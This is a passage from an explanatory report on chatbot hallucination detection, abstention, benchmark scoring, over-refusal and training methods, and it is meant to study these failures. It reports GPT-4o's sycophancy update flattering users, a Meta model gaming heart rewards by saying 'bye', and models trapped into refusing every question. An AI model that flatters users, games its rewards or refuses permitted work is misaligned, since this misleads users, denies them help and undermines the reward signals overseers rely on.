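where p is the share of answers in each group. The result is 0 if ten answers all have the same meaning, and about 1.6 if they are split evenly among five meanings. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) puts the cost of this and a similar method at 5 to 20 generated answers per question.

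This approach fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, generated 15 additional answers to each question and separated the errors that appeared every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors well but did no better than chance, and often worse, on the repeated ones. A mistake that never varies has an entropy of about zero, while correct answers sometimes vary a little, so the mistake can look more reliable than a correct answer.

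Repeated errors also didn't become rarer in larger models, although varying errors did. If this continues, comparing answers will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found a similar difference with another detector. With false alarms limited to 30%, that detector caught 85–94% of varying errors but 58–84% of repeated ones.

A second model can help, because models often repeat different mistakes. A larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated an error. Tan and colleagues improved detection of repeated errors in all their tests by adding a classifier that used the second model's internal state. But the second model isn't fully independent. It may accept another model's mistake even if it wouldn't make that mistake itself, as many of Iyengar's eight judges did.

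Probes, the small classifiers in the first stage of Anthropic's filter, can also detect factual errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude search the web to check names, dates and citations in long answers from several models. They trained probes to predict which of these details were false. Such a probe runs alongside the model, so it can flag a detail as soon as the model generates it. But it needs access to the model's internal state, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chatbots.

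These probes are worse at detecting false claims in which every name and date is real, such as the claim that the Thunderbolt still operates at Coney Island.

A third approach is to split a reply into claims and check each one against sources. This supplies knowledge the model may have lacked, but one sentence can produce dozens of claims, each requiring several searches and calls to a language model. Obeso and colleagues tested their own web-search procedure by planting 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, and it found 729 of them. If the source is already available, comparing the reply with it directly takes less computation. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* cites a tool of this type that averages 74–77% accuracy across supported and unsupported replies.

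The table gives AUROC, the measure used earlier for hedges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The tests used different questions and models, so the rows don't form a strict ranking.

| Detector | Accuracy | Extra cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | AUROC 0.58 on average for a small Llama model | A short additional answer | Li and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | AUROC 0.82–0.92 on varying errors, 0.36–0.54 on repeated ones | 15 additional answers | Tan and colleagues |
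| Probe, short trivia answers | AUROC 0.98; 95% of errors caught at 10% false alarms | Almost none | Obeso and colleagues |
| Probe, long answers | AUROC 0.90; 72% of false details caught at 10% false alarms | Almost none | Obeso and colleagues |
| Web search | 81% of planted errors caught at 16% false alarms | Many searches and model calls | Obeso and colleagues |

The cost column covers only using a detector. Probes also need labeled training data, and Obeso and colleagues describe their labeling as expensive. The labels also contain mistakes because they come from the web-search procedure in the last row.

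Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes both to train a Gemma model and to guide it as it generated answers. The resulting system was 58% less likely to produce false statements than the original model. This reduction combines the effects of training and guidance, so it doesn't show how well the probes would work as a filter alone.

### How reliable are the published scores?

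Some detectors score well because of flaws in the tests. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six popular test collections and found that four put the reference answer into the prompt. On one of these four, a simple comparison of wording, with no access to any model, reached an AUROC of 0.98.

The researchers considered the other two collections, HaluBench and RAGTruth, free of this flaw. On HaluBench, only two methods reliably beat chance, with an average AUROC of about 0.88 across 12 models. Both were probes trained on labeled errors, which fits the theorem by Karbasi and colleagues. On RAGTruth, which tests whether replies are faithful to source passages, none of the 22 methods clearly beat chance.

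Li and colleagues got quite different results. On RAGTruth, they measured an AUROC of 0.84 for MIND, one method that doesn't need labeled errors. They had each model write its own replies and used GPT-4o mini to label them, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all their models on the same replies, which human experts had labeled. This difference in data may explain part of the gap, but Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked nearly as well on text from other models.

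Scores also depend on the task. With the same Llama model, a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.93 on requests that required tool use, but only 0.67 on summaries. A developer would therefore have to test a detector on the chatbot's own conversations before relying on it.

### Blocking whole answers

Even a good detector can be impractical if the filter blocks a whole answer over one suspicious detail. Suppose a chatbot's long answers contain 1,000 names and dates, of which 900 are right. A probe that catches 72% of the false details and raises false alarms on 10% of the true ones would flag 72 false details and 90 true ones. Deleting only the flagged details would raise the share of correct ones from 90% to about 97%. But if false alarms were independent, an entirely correct answer with 20 such details would have only a 12% chance of getting past the filter. Highlighting doubtful details for the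 reader would therefore usually make more sense than blocking the answer.

Blocking is more practical for short answers, but it still removes many correct ones. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by replacing an answer with an admission of ignorance whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Without the probe, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the share of remaining answers that were right, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

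## Does fixing one failure make another worse?

Whether fixing one failure makes another worse depends on the fix. If it changes only how willing a chatbot is to answer, reducing false answers generally increases non-answers. If the chatbot gains information or gets better at recognizing what it doesn't know, both can become rarer.

### Guessing, abstaining and answering vaguely

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. For the other 40, it can guess, abstain, or give a vague answer such as "some time in the last century". Suppose also, for the table, that one guess in ten is right and every vague answer is true.

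| Policy for the other 40 | Right | False | Vague | "I don't know" | Right minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Abstain | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Answer vaguely | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Guessing scores highest on a test that counts only right answers. If the test deducts a point for each false answer, guessing scores lowest, but abstaining and answering vaguely still score the same. Many users would prefer "I don't know" to a vague answer, because it makes clear that they have to look elsewhere.

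The example overstates the benefit of abstaining because it assumes the model can identify exactly the 40 questions it can't answer. Suppose instead that it declines the 40 questions it is least confident about, and would have answered 12 of them correctly. It then gives 52 right answers and 8 false ones. Compared with guessing every time, it avoids 28 false answers but loses 12 right ones. The developer can change this balance by adjusting how confident the model must be to answer, but that adjustment can't produce 60 right answers and no false ones.

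To do better on both counts, the model must either identify more accurately which questions it can answer correctly, or be able to answer more of them. If a search engine raised the number it could answer correctly from 60 to 80 out of 100, only 20 questions would be left to guess at, decline or answer vaguely.

### Was BlenderBot 3 less truthful because it was more specific?

In the news test described earlier, evaluators found BlenderBot 3 more specific than InstructGPT in 76% of decided comparisons. They found it more truthful in 51%, which is practically a tie. If the two models had differed only in how readily they made specific claims, BlenderBot 3 should have been less truthful.

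The likely reason is that BlenderBot 3 had more information. Shuster and colleagues took the news subjects from Wikipedia's list of current events for July 2022, let BlenderBot 3 search the web, and added "news july 2022" to its queries. InstructGPT could rely only on its training, so when it replied that it had heard nothing lately, this was often true. Evaluators found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

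BlenderBot 3 often copied text directly from search results, which made its answers specific but led to errors when a page was outdated, wrong or oddly formatted. Crowdworkers found InstructGPT more sensible than BlenderBot 3 in 57% of comparisons.

The tie on truthfulness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers ignored pairs that evaluators considered equally truthful, and comparing two replies doesn't show how often either model was wrong. The rules also favored cautious replies, since a reply that added conjecture to true statements counted as less truthful than one with only those statements.

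### Abstention and error in newer models

OpenAI compared two of its small models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned above. Kalai and colleagues cite the results as an example of what people miss by measuring only accuracy.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| False | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, with two more right answers per 100 questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave 49 more false ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher on any test that gave one point for a right answer and deducted more than about 0.04 points for a false one.

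The newer model also seems to have chosen well which questions to decline. If o4-mini had abstained on 51 more questions picked at random, it would have lost about 12 right answers, but the newer model gave only two fewer than o4-mini. This comparison assumes that the two models know about the same amount, which their similar accuracy suggests but doesn't prove. gpt-5-thinking-mini still didn't abstain often enough to be reliable, since more than half of the answers it gave were false.

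OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might use their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer. However, o4-mini, also a reasoning model, almost never abstained, so reasoning alone doesn't make a model abstain.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about a wide range of people, places and things. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama gave false descriptions of 30.0% and Gemma of 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%.

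Some models declined far more questions, including GPT-oss-20B (56%), GPT-5-Mini (50%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). The researchers think this seriously limits the models' usefulness, and recommend that models tell the user where to find reliable information when they decline to answer. But a high rate is justified if the model would have answered nearly all of the declined questions wrongly. To find out, a tester would have to make the model answer those questions and count the correct answers.

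### Benchmarks that penalize false answers

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that four well-known benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) reward guessing in the way described earlier, and warns about using such benchmarks for training. It connects their scoring to an experiment in which training a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made it more prone to tool hallucination, such as trying to use a tool that doesn't exist.

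An exception is the benchmark that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built for the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The models have no access to the web, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of abstentions. A false answer therefore costs as much as a right one earns, which by the scoring rule described earlier makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

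Some of the partially correct answers are vague. If the right figure is 24.8, for example, an answer of 25 counts as partially correct and scores the same as an abstention. A model could therefore avoid some penalties by answering a little less precisely than the question required.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of false answers among the questions a model didn't get fully right, or i / (p + i + a). So a model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 100%. The next table converts the published rates into shares of all questions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from rounded results.

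| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | False, of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score of the 36 models tested, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly. It gave three fewer correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5, but about 18 fewer false ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest false answers of these four models, but it also gave far fewer correct ones.

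A model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. No model came close, since even the one that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. But a low score can come from few right answers or many wrong guesses, so readers also need the number of right answers.

More capable models weren't reliably better. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis's general index but poorly here, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well here. These results are from November 2025, and all four models in the table have successors. The error rates are much higher than users would normally see, because the researchers selected questions that leading models found hard.

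### Teaching a model when to abstain

If tests penalize false answers, developers have a reason to train models to abstain, but this training can easily make them abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) compares several training methods. Models rewarded only for right answers were highly accurate but never abstained. Three earlier methods that encourage abstention did get models to abstain, but made them significantly less accurate than they were without the training.

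In some training runs, the model quickly learned to decline every question, which KARL calls the "abstention trap". This probably happens because a model that is mostly wrong early in training scores better by declining than by answering, and once it stops answering, it can't earn rewards for correct answers. KARL's method adjusts the reward according to which questions the model appears able to answer. With this method, accuracy rose about as fast as when only correct answers earned a reward, while the model kept abstaining much more often, so the method improved the trade-off rather than just making the model more cautious.

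In a test with 50 questions, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that telling GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated false answers, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Judging by the overall scores, that 10% is probably one question per model, so the test shows that over-caution occurs but is too small to measure how often.

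### Chatbots that stopped declining news questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that non-answers fell from 31% in August 2024 to 0% in August 2025, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard calls this a "structural tradeoff" and attributes it to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable sites.

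The headline figure leaves out the rise in correct rebuttals, from 51% of replies in 2024 to 65% in 2025. A press release from NewsGuard (2025) gives a combined figure for falsehoods and non-answers of 49% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, and the remaining replies rebutted the false claim. For every 100 replies, there were 31 fewer non-answers, 14 more rebuttals and 17 more falsehoods. For someone who considers a false answer as harmful as a correct one is useful, the chatbots got slightly worse overall, but for someone who considers it half as harmful, they got better.

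The choice of month matters a lot. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) covers July, and an earlier NewsGuard report (2025) covers June.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Rebutted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

If the anniversary report had appeared a month earlier, correct rebuttals would have replaced almost all the lost non-answers, and falsehoods would have risen by only two points. The chatbots can't have changed that much between July and August. NewsGuard uses new claims each time, and it used only ten in August, so a few difficult ones can shift the result by many points. It also tested eleven chatbots in July but ten in August.

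Some non-answers in these audits aren't evasive. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard put each claim to the chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a malicious request meant to get round the chatbot's safeguards. Declining to write propaganda is a reasonable response to a malicious request, but NewsGuard counts it as a failure because the chatbot hasn't rebutted the claim.

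NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods at a rate of more than 28% in January 2026. This is lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so it doesn't establish a trend.

In a separate test in July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots rebutted the stories about three quarters of the time. That looks better than the results of the earlier audits, but this test had no malicious requests, which are probably the hardest.

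NPR's results also suggest that web search doesn't have to make chatbots less truthful. All six chatbots had web search, and they left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse, but they varied widely: Google's rebutted most of the stories, while Bing's failed to rebut most of theirs. Much therefore depends on how a product uses the pages it finds.

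NPR didn't count a false answer as a rebuttal even if it was hedged. For example, when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

### Safety against over-refusal

A chatbot that declines more dangerous requests may also decline more harmless ones. The seven systems tested on the questions about suicide allow a rough check. Those that directly answered a smaller share of the high-risk questions also tended to directly answer a smaller share of the very-low-risk ones. The correlation between the two shares is about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

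Gemini and Ash account for most of this correlation, because they seldom answered either the safest or the high-risk questions directly. The other five answered all the safest questions but differed widely on high-risk ones. GPT-5, for example, was much more careful with high-risk questions than GPT-5.1 without evading any more of the safest ones. A correlation between systems mostly reflects the choices their developers made, and doesn't show that greater safety requires more over-refusal.

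In Jordan's tests, Claude Opus 5 and its filter together refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 14% of the harmless ones. If the model would have refused the prompts the filter blocked at the same rates as the rest, the filter increased refusals of harmful prompts by only about one percentage point, but refusals of harmless prompts by about eight. This estimate treats all harmful prompts as equally dangerous.

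### Have newer models improved on several failures at once?

BlenderBot 3 did better than the first BlenderBot on several failures, but not all. Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers rate conversations with both chatbots, and used automatic tools to check the underlying models' unfiltered replies.

| | First BlenderBot | BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated knowledgeable | 14.7% | 46.4% |
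| Replies rated factually incorrect | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Replies rated engaging | 93.9% | 88.1% |
| Flagged as unsafe, after harmless messages | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Flagged as unsafe, after hostile provocation | 16.1% | 27.8% |

BlenderBot 3 gave three times as many knowledgeable replies and made fewer than half as many factual errors, so becoming more informative didn't make it less accurate. But it was less engaging, and without a filter it was much easier to provoke. The 3-billion-parameter version was about as knowledgeable as the largest one and got only 3.3% of its replies wrong, so size was not the only reason for the factual gains. BlenderBot 3 also had web search and different training data, and these ratings can't separate the effects of the three.

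In OpenAI's results, given in earlier sections, GPT-6 Astra refused fewer harmless requests, added fewer needless caveats, made fewer errors in conversations that users had flagged, and better handled severe risks that depend on context. These results touch on all four failures and suggest a broader improvement, because a model that had only become more or less cautious would be unlikely to improve in all these ways.

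Each finding comes from a different set of conversations, so a model could improve on one set and get worse on another without the findings showing it. A model can, for example, make fewer errors on flagged conversations by declining to answer more often, including when it could have answered correctly. A stricter comparison would give the old and new models the same questions, with search on for both or off for both, and count right, false, vague and declined answers separately.

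## What reduces these failures besides filtering?

Developers can also change the replies a model generates, instead of blocking some of them afterwards. In experiments, training has reduced evasive, false and unsafe replies, but there is less evidence about vague ones. The main risk is that users or raters sometimes reward flattery, friendly goodbyes or confident guesses, and the model learns to produce them.

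### Learning from good and bad replies

Meta used conversations from BlenderBot 3's public site to train its successor, BlenderBot 3x. Ordinary fine-tuning would have taught the model to imitate the bad replies along with the good ones, so the developers used the Cringe loss, which is designed for learning from bad examples (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022, *The CRINGE Loss*). A loss is a number that the training algorithm tries to reduce.

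Good replies go through ordinary fine-tuning. For a bad reply, the algorithm does the following at each token:

1. The model scores every token that could come next.
2. The algorithm sets aside the token from the bad reply and picks one of the model's other top choices at random, favouring the more probable ones.
3. It adjusts the model to raise the score of the chosen token relative to the bad one.

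If the bad token has score b and the alternative has score a, the loss is log(1 + exp(b − a)). Suppose a reply labeled bad describes the Thunderbolt as "open". The model gives "open" a score of 2, and the algorithm picks "closed", with a score of 1, as the alternative, so the loss is 1.31. If training changes the scores to 0 for "open" and 2 for "closed", the loss falls to 0.13.

The developer doesn't have to write a better reply, but the model must already have a sensible alternative among its top choices. If the algorithm had picked "popular" instead of "closed", the model would have learned nothing about the demolition. The loss also applies to every token of a bad reply, including harmless words such as "the".

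After this training, the model generates new replies, a classifier labels them good or bad, and the process repeats. The new replies are useful because they contain the mistakes the updated model still makes.

Adolphs and colleagues tested the method on a chatbot with 400 million parameters. The share of safe replies to toxic messages rose from 59.4% to 94.5% after one round of training and to 99.9% with repeated rounds. When a separate classifier instead chose among several candidate replies, which is close to filtering, the share reached only 74.6%. The 99.9% figure is probably too high because the same classifier labeled replies for the repeated rounds and judged the results, but a check with a different tool also found a strong improvement.

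For BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues labeled replies with their reward model and an updated safety classifier, and trained the 175-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Paid raters then judged replies from each version.

| Raters' verdict | BlenderBot 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85.3% | 88.7% | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Ignoring the last turn | 3.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
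| Off topic | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Nonsensical | 4.6% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Repeating | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Inappropriate | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Replies that ignored the user's last message, the category closest to evasion, fell by three quarters. Nonsensical replies became more common in the first round and fell below the starting level only in the third.

Users of the public site complained slightly more often about nonsense, as described earlier, and their complaints about repetition rose from 0.15% to 0.26% of messages. But if the 957 conversations behind these figures were as long as the earlier ones, they contained about 11,600 bot messages, so users marked at most about 30 of BlenderBot 3x's messages as repetitive. The raters' test was also limited, because it used 213 conversations with safe content and each model only had to write the next reply.

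It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the Cringe loss. In tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, the reward model rated 83.3% of replies as good before the new training. This rose to 90.3% when the researchers trained the chatbot only on replies labeled good, and to 90.4% when they also used the bad ones. Adding the bad replies did raise the chatbot's overlap score with expert-written replies from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round of training raised the share rated good to 94.5%, so selecting good replies and repeating the process probably account for much of the gain. Before the full-size model's second round, the researchers also added labeling rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation.

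This training didn't make the smaller model safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, and the researchers needed the canned-message training described earlier to fix this.

### When users reward the wrong replies

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o three days after completing its release because the model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but together they probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

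OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this. It released the update anyway. Thumbs-up data was a poor check because the same kind of data had helped to train the model.

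Meta had a similar problem with heart reactions, which Meta AI users give to about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict them. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of a Llama model with real users.

| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
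|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users, relative to the first version | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model had learned to end conversations, because users often give a heart to a friendly goodbye. With the larger reward, it sometimes repeated "bye" turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear. Users who wanted to continue got a new kind of evasive answer. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so rewarding hearts is unlikely to reduce factual errors.

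A user's next message can be more informative than a heart. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. Their method adds the complaint to the original prompt and calculates how probable each token of the first reply would have been with this hint. The training signal for a token is

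log (probability with the complaint / probability without it)

If a filler word has a probability of 0.4 without the complaint and 0.01 with it, the signal is −3.7, and training makes the word less likely in similar conversations. Words that become more probable get a positive signal. This method seems well suited to vague answers, since a complaint such as "just tell me the year" should lower the probability of the padding but not of the year.

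The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Most gains were modest. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. None of the benchmarks measures vague or evasive answers, so the method's effect on them is unknown.

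*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from learning from users' written feedback, and lists safer reward models as a next step. Learning from follow-up messages doesn't remove the risk behind the GPT-4o withdrawal. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking replies, and that their method can't distinguish such feedback from useful feedback.

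### Partial answers instead of refusals

When a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, its response depends heavily on how a request is worded. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused when a second prompt asked for the same details more bluntly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give more weight to the safety of its reply than to the apparent intent of the request.

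The training has two stages. First, a model answers requests with OpenAI's written safety policy in its prompt. It can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest an alternative. A second model removes unsafe answers, and the developers train the chatbot on the rest without showing it the policy. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot's replies earn a reward of

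r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering something else of use.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without saying whose it is. The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Declines and suggests a locksmith | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
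| Explains how such locks work and how to order a spare key | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Gives full instructions for picking the lock | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The flat refusal gets the lowest reward, although it is perfectly safe. Even the lock-picking instructions get more, so the method works only if seriously harmful replies get a safety score close to zero. In OpenAI's scheme, severe violations get a safety score of exactly zero, which no amount of helpfulness can offset.

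Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four replies to each. For a controlled comparison, they trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the others. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though the two differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

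Helpfulness, which an automatic grader scored from 1 to 4 for safe replies only, also rose. In the controlled comparison, the gain was small on harmless and dual-use prompts but more than a full point on malicious ones. A model can gain a point on malicious prompts without complying with them, because a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with general safety advice scores 2.

In a separate test, people compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

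| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model's reply | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The unsafe replies that remained were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automatic grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

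Safe completions deliberately replace some refusals with vague answers. When a full answer could be dangerous, the model gives general information and withholds details. This is reasonable if the chatbot says what it is leaving out. In its reply to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 listed the details it wouldn't give and referred the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data. If a chatbot leaves out details without saying so, the user may think the answer is complete, which can be worse than a refusal.

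The published scores don't show how often that happens, because a partial answer and a concrete alternative both score 3, whether or not the model says it left something out. The small gain on harmless prompts is some evidence that the model didn't become vaguer when answering them.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar replies without retraining the model. Their system adjusts the numbers inside the network while it generates a reply, pushing the reply first towards a refusal and then gradually towards an explanation or alternative. It does this only when the network's internal state resembles the one that usually precedes a refusal.

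With ALTSTEER, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmful prompts that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. But the share of alternatives that contained unsafe content rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Safe and unsafe alternatives together became three times as common, so unsafe ones went from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. Qwen2.5 7B already offered alternatives in most replies, and ALTSTEER changed little. A longer reply to a harmful request has more room for harmful content, and ALTSTEER has no equivalent of the factor s in OpenAI's reward to penalize it.

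### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. They compared this with training in which "I don't know" also earned −1.

The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times and makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average for that question. Suppose a model gives one right answer, two false ones and one "I don't know". With TruthRL's reward, the average is −0.25, so "I don't know" is above average and becomes more probable. If two answers are right and one is false, the average is 0.25, and "I don't know" becomes less probable. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it gets wrong more often than right.

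The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions. The last column is the remainder after subtracting right and false answers.

| | Right | False | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without search results** | | | |
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong marking | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With search results** | | | |
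| Original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Right-or-wrong marking | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Kalai and colleagues' argument about tests that reward guessing lacked an experiment like this one, which changed only the marking and kept the same model and training algorithm. When the model had no search results, right-or-wrong marking eliminated abstention and raised the share of false answers by ten percentage points.

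TruthRL more than halved the share of false answers. Without search results, the share of right answers fell by only about one point, so the original model had got most of the newly declined questions wrong. With search results, TruthRL gave more right answers and far fewer false ones than the original model. But it gave about eight fewer right answers per 100 questions than a model trained with right-or-wrong marking, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would have no reason to use it. Even with search results, nearly a fifth of the answers were still false, possibly because the results lacked the answer or the model misread them.

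Kalai and colleagues proposed an adjustable penalty for wrong answers on tests, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty in its training reward. The paper suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help, the same value as in TruthRL, and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would need 99% confidence to answer.

Fixed rewards of this kind can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* traces this to questions on which all the model's attempts are either false or "I don't know", because training on these always favours abstaining. Once every attempt at a question is "I don't know", all the attempts earn the same reward and the model learns nothing more from that question. TruthRL's Llama model did not abstain too much, but a Qwen model of similar size gave no answer to 68.5% of questions when it had no search results. The original Qwen model answered only 22.7% correctly,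 so most of these abstentions were justified.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is encouraging for commercial chatbots, which are much larger than the models in TruthRL. But long answers that mix right and wrong claims are harder to mark than answers to short factual questions.

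### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing only between an answer and "I don't know", a model can state how likely its answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions. At a confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

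Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives its confidence as 100%, its average reward is −0.4, but if it gives 30%, the average is 0.09. In general, when an answer has probability p of being right, a stated confidence of p gives the highest average reward, which is p². Since p² increases with p, the model also gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

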